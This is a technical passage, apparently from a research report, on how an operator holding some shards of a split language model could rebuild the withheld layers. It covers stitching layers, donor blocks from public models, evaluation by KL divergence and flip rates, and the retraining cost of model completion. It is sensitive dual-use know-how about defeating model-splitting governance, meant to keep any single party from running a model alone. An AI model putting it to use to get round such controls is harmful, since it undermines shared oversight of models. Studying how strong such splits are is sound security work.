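The two methods can select different maps. Suppose B's next layer uses only the combination 2h₁ − h₂ from a two-entry activation, and B's own activation would be (3, 1), which gives 5. A map that outputs (2.9, 1.3) has a squared error of only 0.1, but gives the next layer 4.5. A map that outputs (0, −5) has a squared error of 45, but gives the next layer 5. Direct matching would select the first map, and task-loss matching would select the second.

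### Early results with image classifiers

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015. According to Bansal and colleagues, the pair found that certain early layers of a scene-recognition network were compatible with AlexNet, an image classifier. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues report in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) that the hybrid networks, joined by 1×1 convolutions, came close to the original accuracy in many cases. With shallow layers, this could happen even when the first network had learned a different task.

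Bansal and colleagues tested the idea much more widely, using task-loss matching. They trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The designs included ordinary, narrow, wide and very deep ResNets (image networks with residual connections) and a vision transformer. Joining the two networks in a pair, at any layer, raised the error by at most about 3 percentage points. On ImageNet, a larger collection, joining networks trained without labels to one trained with labels raised the error by at most about 5 points.

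Better early layers could improve the network they were joined to. Bansal and colleagues joined early layers trained on 25,000 images to the later layers of a network trained on 10,000, and the combined network performed better than the original 10,000-image network. Early layers from a wider network also improved a narrower one, but not the other way round.

Csiszárik and colleagues compared the two fitting methods on pairs of networks with the same design but different starting weights. They used a simple 10-layer network and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and Inception V1 on photographs of celebrities. Task-loss matching kept almost all of ResNet-20's accuracy at most layers. Its worst result was 80 per cent of the original accuracy, just after ResNet-20's first layer. Direct matching did noticeably worse. It worked fairly well at many layers but failed completely at several others.

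Without a map, the joined networks had an average cross-entropy (a measure of how far their predictions were from the second network's) of 6.99 for the 10-layer design and 4.69 for ResNet-20. Both are worse than the 2.30 they would have scored by giving all ten classes equal probability.

The methods also work well in sequence. When Csiszárik and colleagues started task-loss matching from random maps, training sometimes got stuck at a poor solution, but starting from the least-squares map worked consistently well. As the predictions improved, the converted activations moved further from the second network's own. They had to move away at first because the least-squares map was already the closest linear fit, but the experiment shows that the closest fit did not give the best predictions.

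### High accuracy from layers that don't correspond

Bansal and colleagues joined only layers at the same position in both networks. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined every layer of one network to every layer of the other, for all 256 ordered pairs of 16 small ResNets. Accuracy was high whenever the sending layer was proportionally at least as deep in its network as the receiving layer was in its own, so a layer near the end of one network could feed a layer near the start of another. They had expected each layer to work well only with one or two layers at a similar depth.

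Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations for why a late layer can be stitched to an early one. The late layer may still contain enough information to recreate the activations expected at the early layer, or at least the class of the image, which is all the stitched network has to pass on. Or the map may be "hacking" the second network by giving it unnatural activations that happen to produce the right answer. To test this, they compared their maps, which were trained on the task loss, with maps trained to match activations directly. Their maps usually produced activations further from the expected ones, but not by enough to settle the question.

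Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence for the second explanation. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, then stitched layers both within and between networks. A sensible measure of similarity should score each layer as most similar to itself. Direct matching always did, while task-loss matching did so for 64 per cent of the ResNet layers and only 24 per cent of the transformer layers.

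They also trained detectors to distinguish a layer's normal activations from abnormal ones. In most cases, the detectors almost perfectly separated the activations produced by task-loss matching from normal ones, although the stitched networks were usually very accurate. Some maps came to produce abnormal activations even when they joined a layer to itself and initially left its activations unchanged. When direct matching gave high accuracy, its activations looked normal.

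Direct matching worked less well between different networks. When layers were compared by the accuracy of the stitched network, it identified the corresponding layer 66 per cent of the time in ResNets and 12 per cent of the time in vision transformers. Guessing among the transformers' 12 layers would be right about 8 per cent of the time. Balogh and Jelasity tested only image classifiers, so it is unclear how well either result applies to language models.

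### Why this matters less to an operator

These findings undermine task-loss matching as a measure of similarity. If a map can get the right answer from B by feeding it abnormal activations, high accuracy does not show that A and B represent images in the same way. Someone who only wants a working model can accept this, because the accuracy is real either way. Balogh and Jelasity similarly say that practical uses of stitching may succeed without any underlying similarity.

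This still matters to an operator for two reasons. First, a map that relies on unusual activations may work on text like its training data but fail on other text, although these experiments did not test for that. Second, the trick may be harder in a language model. A CIFAR-10 classifier only has to pass on which of ten classes an image belongs to, while a language model has to predict one of many thousands of tokens at every position, and its later layers attend to the converted activations of all the earlier tokens.

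The choice of method also depends on which layers the operator holds, because task-loss matching needs every layer after the join, while direct matching needs only recorded activations. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that matching only the output is too loose, and that direct matching is too strict because it penalises errors that would not affect the later layers. Its method therefore also trains the map to reproduce the second network's activations at the layers after the join.

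In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) joined DINOv2 and SigLIP2, two large image models with different training data and objectives, using a small two-layer network as the map. Training the map to match the second model's activations at the join left only a tiny error there, but the frozen layers after the join amplified it, especially when the join was early. Training the map to match the second model's final activations worked better.

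The table shows accuracy on a difficult image-classification task when the first 2 of DINOv2's 24 layers fed into SigLIP2. For the unmodified models, the researchers trained only a linear classifier on the final activations.

| Model or fitting method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DINOv2 alone | 46.7% |
| SigLIP2 alone | 53.5% |
| Task-loss matching | 25.1% |
| Direct matching | 49.4% |
| Matching the final activations | 51.4% |
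| Matching the final activations, then task-loss matching | 51.7% |

Task-loss matching did badly here because the training signal had to pass through 22 frozen layers to reach a map with random starting weights. With the join after layer 22, it reached 68.6 per cent by itself and 71.8 per cent when it started from a map that matched the final activations. The map also learned the task, so the higher scores do not mean that later joins preserve the original better. The early-join results still suggest that an operator who has all the later layers and a record of the model's final activations should first train the map to match those activations.

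### Stitching language models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined small and large models from the same family to reuse the small model's interpretability tools on the large one. They fitted affine maps in both directions by direct matching, with a penalty that encouraged each map to undo the other. They trained the maps on two passes through 180,000 samples of web text. Each sample was 512 tokens long for the Pythia and GPT-2 pairs (about 92 million tokens in total) and 128 tokens long for the Gemma models (about 23 million).

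The table gives the loss on new text, with the equivalent perplexity in brackets.

| Early layers | Late layers | Late-layer model alone | Stitched model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | Pythia 160M | 3.14 (23.1) | 3.99 (54.1) |
| Pythia 160M | Pythia 70M | 3.60 (36.6) | 4.21 (67.4) |
| GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | 2.77 (16.0) | 3.08 (21.8) |
| GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 small | 3.07 (21.5) | 3.35 (28.5) |
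| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | 2.36 (10.6) | 3.28 (26.6) |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B | 2.52 (12.4) | 2.73 (15.3) |

All six stitched models could predict text, so one matrix and a constant vector convert much of what one model represents into a form the other can use. But the smallest increase in perplexity was 2.9 points, well above the half-point difference that Long and colleagues gave as an example of equivalence. Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model limits the result, and none of the stitched models beat the weaker of the two models it was made from. The best case was GPT-2 small feeding into GPT-2 medium, which did about as well as GPT-2 small alone.

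This differs from the image experiments, in which better early layers improved a weaker network. One likely reason is that Bansal and colleagues trained their maps on the task, while Chen and colleagues matched activations. Training the maps on the task loss might have lowered the language models' losses, but would have required running the second half of each model during training. Fitting the Pythia maps to stored activations took only about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, which a modern graphics card can do in about a minute.

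The maps were also less useful for chat. When Chen and colleagues transferred vectors meant to make chat models follow formatting instructions, the effect was weaker than with vectors that changed the language of the reply. They suspect the cause was the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation, which do not occur in ordinary web text. An operator who records live conversations would have those tokens in the training data.

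Two studies from 2026 test stitching in other Llama models, but neither reports how much performance is lost by joining their residual streams. *KLAS* (Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) fed the output of the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B into the late layers of the 3B model, then fine-tuned the result for ten passes through the data. The team chose where to join the models by comparing the next-token predictions that simple classifiers made from each layer's output. On TruthfulQA, a question-answering test, a stitched model with 2.6 billion weights scored 0.645 for word overlap with reference answers, compared with 0.631 for a model of about the same size joined according to layer count. Careful placement helped a little, but the study gives no scores for the original models on this test.

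*BridgeKV* (2026) translates a different set of activations, the stored attention keys and values. Llama 3.1 8B processes the prompt, and a map converts its keys and values so that Llama 3.2 1B can generate the answer. On questions about stories, a linear map scored 64.38 on a measure of overlap with the reference answers. Adding a small nonlinear correction raised the score to 66.99, while a purely nonlinear map reached only 64.83. The linear part gave training a stable start, and the correction could then be trained to fix the linear map's errors. A similar correction might help at the joins in a residual stream, but this experiment does not test that.

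### Fine-tuned models and their public originals

The best donor is a model that shares its ancestry with the withheld one. Many companies fine-tune a public model, which changes the weights but usually leaves the layers compatible. An operator could then put the public model's layers into the gap without a stitching layer.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, connected the early layers of one version of a language model to the late layers of another version of the same model, without a stitching layer. Laubrock used the released original and supervised fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example conversations. The combined models wrote fluent text wherever the layers were joined, with a perplexity of 8.2 to 9.4 for OLMo 2 and 6.0 to 6.7 for Apertus.

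Stitched models that wrote fluent text could still do badly on some tasks. Laubrock asked the models whether German textbook summaries came from a human or an AI, and scored how well their answers separated the two groups. A score of 0 means chance, and a negative score means that the model tended to swap the two. The original Apertus scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned version −0.04. A stitched model with the first eight layers from the fine-tuned version and the other 24 from the original scored −0.50, lower than both parents. Fine-tuning had barely changed performance on a test of factual statements, and on that test the stitched models scored within or very close to the range of their parents.

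Compatibility may also vary between models. Laubrock found that fine-tuning barely changed how OLMo 2 and Apertus represented input text, but noticeably changed Gemma 3's representations. Heavier fine-tuning might therefore make the public original less suitable as a donor.

An operator could easily check whether a public donor fits. If it holds some of the model's stages, it can compare their weights with those of public models. Otherwise, it can run known text through a public model and compare the activations with its recordings. Even an imperfect donor would provide good starting weights for layer-wise regression, which could then learn what fine-tuning had changed. Withholding a few layers therefore probably protects a fine-tuned public model much less than a model trained from scratch.

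If the model was trained from scratch, the operator has to find another source of layers, such as a smaller public model from the same family or an earlier version of the same model. A network might change the form of its activations over time to make borrowing between versions harder. The operator would then need bridge matrices to convert between the forms.

Layers from an unrelated model are less certain to work. Large models with different training can be compatible, as with DINOv2 and SigLIP2, but those two process images. Chen and colleagues used only language models that shared a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. If the tokenisers differ, the 50th token in one model may cover different words from the 50th in the other, so it is unclear which activations should match.

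If a public model is as good as the withheld one, an operator who only wants similar performance can use the public model. Borrowing layers is worthwhile only if the withheld model is better than the donor. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the stitched models never did better than their weaker parent. But those models took everything before the join from one parent. A donor for a short middle block would supply far less of the model, so the result may not carry over.

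### A donor block with a join at each end

Replacing a withheld middle block with a donor's layers takes two stitching layers, one on each side. The first maps X_in to the activations that enter the donor's layers, and the second maps the activations that leave them to X_out. If the operator knows the text behind X_in and X_out, it can run that text through the donor and fit each stitching layer separately by direct matching. This requires both models to split the text into the same tokens.

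The operator can also train both maps together to minimise

‖S₂(D(S₁(X_in))) − X_out‖²

This needs only the paired samples and the donor's middle layers. It doesn't require the text or a shared tokeniser, because D processes one vector for each of the withheld model's tokens. It also lets S₁ learn whatever input makes D most useful, even if the donor would never produce that input. The donor's layers might still work poorly on vectors for unfamiliar tokens.

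Chen and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how much the maps alone could raise the loss. They converted a model's activations into the other model's form and straight back, with no donor layers in between. The round trip from the smaller model raised the loss by less than 1 per cent. The round trip from the larger model raised it from 2.77 to 2.81 for GPT-2 medium and from 2.36 to 2.66 for Gemma 2 9B. The smaller model has shorter activation vectors, so some of the larger model's information is lost in the conversion.

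Residual connections offer a way around this loss. As with Yun and colleagues' linear map, the donor needs to predict only what the missing block adds to X_in:

g(X_in) = X_in + S₂(D(S₁(X_in)) − S₁(X_in))

with S₂ now a plain matrix. If the donor's layers add nothing, the original vector passes through intact. The narrower donor then limits only the change it can contribute.

Some published work comes close to this arrangement. *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs* (2025) defines a stitched model in which a middle run of layers comes from another model with the same number of layers, with no stitching layer at either end. Bansal and colleagues trained the first three and last three layers of an image classifier on 5,000 images, froze them, and trained the layers in between on the full dataset. The resulting network's accuracy was within 2 percentage points of the original's.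 This shows that new middle layers can learn to work between frozen outer ones, but these layers were trained on labelled images, not taken from another model.

None of the language-model losses reported here comes from a model containing an independently trained donor block with a fitted map at each end. In such a model, the donor's layers could amplify errors from the first map, and the original model's later layers could amplify any remaining error.

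A test would also have to show that the donor's layers contribute something. Two linear maps with nothing between them are equivalent to one, and Yun and colleagues' single map already brought Llama 3.1 8B to 60 per cent with seven layers missing. Because donor layers have residual connections, they could pass most of their input straight through, so that the maps produced most of the benefit. A donor for that gap would therefore have to score clearly higher than the single map, and also beat the same layers with random weights.

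## Testing whether the rebuilt model matches the original

An operator can compare a rebuilt model with the original at the boundary of the withheld block, at the model's final output, and on tasks. The boundary test needs only recorded activations. The other two need every layer after the block, but they don't need the original's output probabilities, because an operator that has recorded whole sequences can run the recorded X_out through the later layers to get the original's predictions.

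The operator has to run every comparison on text that was not used to fit the replacement. Tokens from one passage resemble each other, so this means setting aside whole documents rather than scattered tokens.

### Error at the boundary

The normalised squared error described earlier divides the error by the size of X_out or, more informatively, by the size of the change X_out − X_in. Cosine similarity compares only directions. For a predicted vector a and a recorded vector b, it is

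cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

so doubling every prediction has no effect on it.

A few enormous activation values can make both measures look good even when the fit is poor. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found these values in only two of Llama 2 7B's 4,096 coordinates, on a few tokens. They are also easy to predict. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that once such a value appears, the token's vector keeps nearly the same length and direction through the middle layers, whatever the input.

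Suppose the recorded vector is (100, 1, −2, 2) and the replacement predicts (100, −1, 2, −2), so the three small coordinates all have the wrong sign. The squared error is 36 and the squared length of the target is 10,009, which gives a normalised error of 0.0036. The cosine similarity is 0.998. On the three small coordinates alone, the normalised error is 36/9 = 4, four times the error of predicting zero.

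Dividing by the change exposes the problem if the large value was already in the vector when it entered the block. With an incoming vector of (100, 0, 0, 0), the squared change is 9 and the score is again 4. But if the incoming vector is (1, 0, 0, 0), the block itself creates the large value, and the score falls back to 0.0037. This can happen in real models. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the large values to one feed-forward part, where a single input coordinate controls whether they appear. An owner might withhold the layer that contains this part.

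A separate score for each coordinate avoids this. For coordinate j, the operator divides the squared error by the coordinate's variation around its own average:

r_j = Σ (predicted − recorded)² / Σ (recorded − average)²

A value of 1 means the replacement does no better than always predicting the average. The operator can then look at the median and the worst coordinates, and separately score the few tokens with enormous values.

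### Similarity indices and the rotation problem

Researchers who compare two networks often use an index that ignores differences they consider unimportant, such as the order of the units. A common one is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the relationships between tokens instead of the vectors themselves. Let R and R′ hold the two sets of activations, with one row for each of N tokens. The matrices S = RRᵀ and S′ = R′R′ᵀ then contain the dot product of every pair of tokens. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, give the formula

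CKA = HSIC(S, S′) / √(HSIC(S, S) × HSIC(S′, S′))

where

HSIC(S, S′) = tr(S H S′ H) / (N − 1)²

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and H subtracts averages so that only differences between tokens count. CKA ranges from 0 to 1.

The table shows which changes to one set of activations leave each score the same. Orthogonal Procrustes finds the rotation or reflection that brings one set closest to the other and measures the remaining distance. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the combinations of coordinates in the two sets that correlate most strongly.

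| Measure | Changes it ignores |
|---|---|
| Squared error | None |
| Cosine similarity | Lengthening or shortening any vector |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | Rotating, reflecting or reordering the coordinates |
| CKA, with dot products | The same, plus multiplying all vectors by one positive factor or adding one constant vector |
| CCA | Any invertible matrix, plus adding one constant vector |

These changes affect the output of later layers. Take three tokens with activations (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−2, −1). Rotating them by 90 degrees gives (0, 2), (−1, 0) and (1, −2). The dot products between tokens are the same in both sets, for example −4 between the first and third, so S = S′ and CKA is exactly 1. Suppose the next layer has a unit that computes ReLU of the first coordinate. It outputs 2, 0 and 0 on the original activations but 0, 0 and 1 on the rotated ones, so it responds to the third token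 instead of the first. The normalised squared error between the two sets of activations is 2, twice the error of predicting zero for everything.

A stitching layer could undo the rotation, so a high CKA can help an operator find donor layers worth joining, but it can't show that a finished replacement works. Some indices are even less useful on small samples. Klabunde and colleagues cite the criticism that CCA treats any two full-rank sets of activations as equivalent when there are fewer tokens than coordinates, which for Llama 3.1 8B means fewer than 4,096 tokens.

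### How boundary errors reach the output

The effect of a boundary error depends on its direction as well as its size. Suppose two words are the only candidates for the next token, and the later layers compute the gap between their scores from two boundary activations, h₁ and h₂, as 10h₁ + 0.1h₂ plus a constant. The gap is 0.5, which gives the leading word a probability of 62 per cent. An error of −0.1 in h₁ reduces the gap to −0.5, so the other word takes the lead. An error of 3 in h₂ is 900 times larger when squared, but it only raises the gap to 0.8 and the probability to 69 per cent, so the same word stays in the lead.

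A large error sometimes has almost no effect on the model's predictions. If the withheld block is the last one in a Llama model, only RMSNorm and the output matrix follow it. RMSNorm divides out the length of the vector, so a replacement whose output vectors are exactly double the original's has a normalised error of 1 but makes practically the same predictions.

Experiments on real models also show that the direction of a change to the activations matters. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) turned activations towards different directions without changing their length, and found that the later layers were more sensitive to some directions than others. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) found that, from the third layer of GPT-2 onwards, the loss was more sensitive to changes along the difference between two real activations than to changes along random directions.

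A replacement's errors may do more damage than random errors of the same size. The closest evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild activations from a small number of features. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites a finding by Gurnee that replacing an early layer's activations with the autoencoder's version changed the model's predictions more than a random error of the same length did. It also cites later work by Lee and Heimersheim, who found that the effect was not unusually large compared with more realistic errors. Either way, adding random noise to X_out would probably underestimate the damage from a replacement with the same squared error.

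A repair can also raise benchmark accuracy while leaving most of the activation error in place. Yun and colleagues tested repairs on Llama 3.1 8B with seven layers missing, measuring the average absolute error in each of the activation vector's 4,096 coordinates. Their own matrix lowered the error throughout the vector. Earlier methods left most coordinates about as wrong as no repair did, and sometimes made them worse, yet one of these methods, LinearPatch, raised benchmark accuracy by more than ten points.

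### Perplexity

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to the actual next token. Calculating the copy's perplexity doesn't involve the original model. Suppose the original assigns probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 to the two tokens of a text, and the copy assigns 0.1 and 0.4. Both models have a perplexity of 5, although their probabilities differ for both tokens.

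Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, saw something similar in quantised models, which store each weight in fewer bits. The quantised models' log-probabilities looked like those of the original models with symmetric noise added. Such noise averages out, so perplexity can stay the same while the model's text gets worse.

Perplexity can also rank repaired models in the wrong order. In Yun and colleagues' tests, a version of LinearPatch, applied after a different method had chosen the seven layers to delete, gave a much better perplexity than their own matrix (16.8 compared with 27.8). But its accuracy was 41.4 per cent, compared with 60.0 for their matrix. Chen and colleagues, who developed LLM-Streamline, found the same pattern in Llama 2 7B. Choosing layers by their effect on perplexity gave a perplexity of 12.1 and an average task score of 35.0, while choosing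 by cosine similarity gave 19.7 and 39.1.

### Comparing output distributions

Direct comparisons give both models the same text and compare their predictions at every position. Let p(v) be the original's probability for token v and q(v) the copy's. The two usual measures are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and total variation:

KL = Σ p(v) ln(p(v) / q(v))

TV = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

Both measures are zero when the distributions match, and researchers average them over positions. A third measure is the flip rate, the share of positions at which the most likely token changes.

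If the original gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the copy gives them 0.4, 0.45 and 0.15, KL is about 0.047 and total variation is 0.15. The top token also changes from the first to the second, so this position counts as a flip.

Total variation is the easier of the two to interpret. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) tested 802 altered copies of 19 models, including some with layers removed. The flip rate, the share of top tokens that changed, was typically 1.05 times the total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times in 95 per cent of cases. A total variation of 0.10 therefore means about one top token in ten has changed.

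KL grows roughly with the square of the flip rate, so cutting KL to a quarter only halves the flips. The flip rate at a given KL also varies about fourfold between models and types of text. Across the range Felicio measured, an average KL of 0.04 could mean that between 2.6 and 11.3 per cent of top tokens changed. In maths solutions, most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence, so the same KL means fewer flips than in ordinary prose. Within one model and one collection of text, KL still ranks copies reliably.

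Felicio made the copies by compression and adding noise, not by training a new block. Even among these methods, layer removal produced slightly fewer flips than the others at the same KL, so an operator should count flips directly instead of estimating them from KL.

KL divergence is never negative, but rounding can make a computed value negative or infinite. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) found that the standard calculation was least reliable for the quantised models closest to the original, so more precise arithmetic matters most when the rebuilt model is nearly identical to the original.

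A very small divergence suggests that the rebuilt model's scores will match the original's. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) added increasing amounts of noise to models and found that all of them kept their original accuracy while KL divergence stayed below 0.01. Above 0.01, maths and programming were more sensitive to the noise than looking up information in a text.

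KL can't be used to pick the best of several good copies. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 quantised versions of one model and 41 of another. Across each full set, versions with higher KL tended to have lower benchmark scores (rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86). Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and neither was statistically significant. Perplexity and top-token agreement had the same limitation.

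### Multiple choice and lucky answers

Nikolić and colleagues explain this failure with a simple identity for a test of N questions:

copy's score = original's score + (gains − losses) / N

A question counts as a gain if only the copy answers it correctly, and as a loss if only the original does. KL mainly tracks the total number of gains and losses, while the score depends on gains minus losses.

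LLM-Streamline compared a pruned Llama 2 7B with the original on Race-H, a reading test with 3,498 questions. The pruned model got 305 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly, and got 353 right that the original had missed. Accuracy rose from 35.5 to 36.9 per cent, although 19 per cent of the questions had changed between right and wrong. The original's confidence was lower on those questions, so Chen and colleagues suggest that the pruned model got many of its new correct answers by guessing.

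Dutta and colleagues help explain why gains in correct answers can balance losses. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so small changes to a model alter a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. In one 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B, 5.0 per cent of the original's correct answers on MMLU changed, compared with 13.2 per cent of its incorrect ones. Some of the changed wrong answers become correct.

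Chen and colleagues propose a measure called stability to correct for lucky gains. For each question i, they compute the original model's perplexity on the question followed by each option, then take the standard deviation s_i of those perplexities. A large s_i means that the original clearly prefers some options to others. Stability is

Σ exp(s_i) over questions that both models get right or both get wrong / Σ exp(s_i) over all questions

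If the rebuilt model happens to correctly answer a question the original got wrong, this lowers its stability instead of cancelling a loss elsewhere. The measure also gives more weight to a change when the original was confident.

Llama 2 13B was, oddly, more accurate with the gap left empty than with a feed-forward network in it, but its stability was higher with the network (84.9) than with the gap empty (81.1).

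Stability has weaknesses too. On Race-H, the values of s_i average about 0.001, so the weights are almost identical and stability is close to a simple count of unchanged results. It also counts two different wrong answers as agreement. And it can be high even when accuracy is no better than chance. On CMNLI, a Chinese test with three options, the original Llama 2 7B scored 33.0 per cent, but both repaired versions had a stability of 100. Comparing the chosen options directly and correcting for chance agreement, for example with Cohen's kappa, would deal with the last two problems.

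### Long answers and unfamiliar text

Agreement on single tokens is a poor guide to agreement on long answers. If a copy picked the same token as the original 99 per cent of the time, and each disagreement were independent, only 13 per cent of its 200-token answers would match the original's exactly. Felicio found that disagreements tend to cluster, so the share would probably be higher. But after the first different token, the models are continuing different texts, so the measured agreement no longer applies.

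Some changes to a model's output only swap in harmless synonyms, while others ruin a calculation. Felicio compared two pruned versions of Gemma 3 4B that had the same KL on grade-school maths problems and nearly the same flip rate. One scored 33.3 points below the original and the other 4.8 points above it. Only a test in which the model writes out its solutions can show this difference. Such tests are especially important for reconstruction because LLM-Streamline's repaired models did so badly at maths.

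Testing on text unlike the fitting data can expose other failures. Chen and colleagues fitted their replacements mainly to English. In Llama 3.1 8B, a trained transformer layer brought the MMLU score to within two points of the original's 66.8 per cent. On CHID, which asks for the missing idiom in a Chinese passage, the repaired model scored 54.5 per cent, compared with 73.8 for the original. It lost only one point on CMMLU, a Chinese test of general knowledge, so the change of language can't fully explain the drop on CHID. The replacement may have missed something specific to idioms that the fitting data rarely required.

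An operator can look for such gaps by reserving whole kinds of text, such as one language or all computer code, for testing. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two models can look alike because the test inputs are easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to amplify the differences.

### Which tests suit each goal

None of these tests can prove that an operator has recovered the original weights, because different weights can produce the same outputs on any finite set of inputs. A mismatch on unusual inputs can rule out recovery, but confirming it requires comparing the rebuilt weights with the originals, allowing for reordered or rescaled units. Even if the weights closely match, the outputs still need checking, because small errors in the weights can add up, as they did in the attack on shuffled activations.

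The most direct evidence that the copy behaves like the original is low total variation and a low flip rate on varied new text, together with question-by-question agreement. Boundary error helps find faults during fitting, and it is the only one of these measures that an operator without the later layers can use. CKA can't show that the copy behaves like the original, because it ignores differences that change the output.

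An operator that only wants comparable performance can accept many changed answers, as long as the improvements make up for the losses. It needs to score the copy on tasks, including long written answers in the subjects its users care about. Measuring perplexity takes little compute and helps reject bad copies, but meeting the half-point tolerance that Long and colleagues suggest would not by itself show that a copy is as useful as the original. A copy could also fail that test and still compete with the original on the tasks customers pay for.

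## How many samples and how much compute a reconstruction needs

An operator without recorded activations has to train a replacement by running data through the whole model and correcting its final answers. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) were the first to measure how much training this takes, in *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*. They wanted several parties to share control of a model by each holding some of its layers, so that no party could run it alone. The security of such a split depends on how much training it takes to replace the missing layers, a task they called model completion.

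The hypothetical attacker has the entire training set and all the weights except those of one layer or block. An operator in a sharded language model would usually have less training data, but would also have activations, which this attacker lacks.

### Hardness as a share of training cost

Martic and colleagues trained a model normally and noted how many steps it took to reach each level of performance. They then gave one layer new random weights, retrained the model and counted the steps again. To recover a share α of the original progress, the model has to reach the loss

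ℓ(α) = α × (best loss of the trained model) + (1 − α) × (loss of the untrained model)

and the hardness of completing it is

hardness(α) = (retraining steps to reach ℓ(α)) / (original training steps to reach ℓ(α))

averaged over runs, for the fastest retraining method available.

Suppose an untrained image classifier gets every image wrong and training lowers its error to 40 per cent. Recovering 80 per cent of that progress means reaching an error of 52 per cent. If the original model reached that error after 50,000 batches of images and the damaged model reaches it after 5,000, the hardness is 5,000 / 50,000, or 0.1. If the original went on training to 120,000 batches, partial recovery takes only about 4 per cent as many batches as the full run, a smaller share than the hardness suggests. Hardness can't exceed 1, because an attacker can always start from scratch.

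The main experiments used two image classifiers trained on ImageNet. AlexNet has eight layers and no residual connections, while ResNet50 has 50 layers with residual connections. Joint retraining adjusts every weight in the model, and frozen retraining adjusts only the new ones. The table gives the range of median hardness across the layers and blocks that the researchers reset.

| Network | Retraining | Half recovered | 80% recovered | 90% recovered | Fully recovered |
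|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Joint | 6–18% | 8–22% | 50% | 39–44% |
| AlexNet | Frozen | 20–100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet50 | Joint | 2–9% | 2–10% | 4–39% | 34–36% |
| ResNet50 | Frozen | 2–10% | 1–8% | 2–15% | 100% |

Joint retraining fully recovered both networks with roughly 40 per cent of the original training, and it was the only method to do so with less compute than training from scratch. Frozen retraining must have missed a solution, since putting back the lost weights would restore the model with nothing else changed. For partial recovery of ResNet50, frozen retraining was often better.

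Residual connections seem to make partial recovery easier. Some blocks in ResNet50 have trained weights on the residual connection. When Martic and colleagues reset such a block in the last section of the network but kept those weights, the hardness of 90 per cent recovery under joint retraining fell from 39 to 18 per cent. A transformer's residual connections have no weights, so they always stay intact.

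### How far to trust the 40 per cent

Martic and colleagues describe their results as upper bounds, because they tried only a few retraining methods and faster ones probably exist. The results may also depend on when the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, was lowered. Both networks improve sharply when it drops at scheduled points. In AlexNet, the first drop came after 60,000 batches in the original training and after 30,000 in retraining. The hardness of 90 per cent recovery was 50 per cent for every layer in every joint run, which is exactly 30,000 divided by 60,000. The figures for full recovery are also nearly the same for every layer, and probably reflect a later drop. An attacker who lowered the learning rate sooner might have finished sooner.

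Partial recovery can leave a language model with much higher perplexity than the original. Llama 3.1 8B chooses among 128,256 tokens, so an untrained copy that gave them all equal probability would have a perplexity of 128,256. The trained model's perplexity was about 8.5 in the linear-map experiments. If recovery is the share of the gap in loss (the logarithm of perplexity) between these two models that is closed, 90 per cent recovery corresponds to a perplexity of 22. Staying within the half-point perplexity tolerance that Long and colleagues suggest would require 99.4 per cent recovery. Yun and colleagues' linear map, which brought perplexity to 27.8 with seven layers missing, recovered 88 per cent. The results that achieve partial recovery with few samples or little compute therefore describe models that an owner might not regard as serious copies.

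### Size, position and the right experience

Martic and colleagues compared a small AlexNet with 7.5 million weights and a large one with 54.7 million, and found no significant difference in how hard missing parts were to replace at any level of recovery. Layer size also made little difference within the standard AlexNet. Recovering 80 per cent of the progress took 20 per cent of the training compute for the first layer, which has 35,000 weights, and 22 per cent for a layer with 16.8 million. If a model's knowledge were spread evenly over its weights, a larger missing part would take proportionally more compute to replace.

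The missing layer's position mattered more in A3C, a system that learns to play Atari games by trial and error. Fully recovering its first layer took 66 per cent of the original training, even with the better of the two retraining methods, but recovering the small output layer that estimates the player's prospects took 11 per cent. Martic and colleagues also replaced a lost A3C layer with two new layers, which worked less well than a single layer of the original design.

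Game-playing systems were generally harder to complete than image classifiers, whose training images stay the same whatever the model does. A game-playing system produces its own training data by playing, so when one layer is reset, it plays badly and gathers poor data. Another Atari system, Rainbow, keeps a record of its last million moves and their results. When Martic and colleagues let the damaged system keep the trained system's record, full recovery took 39 to 52 per cent of the original training, depending on the layer. When they erased the record, it took 70 to 71 per cent.

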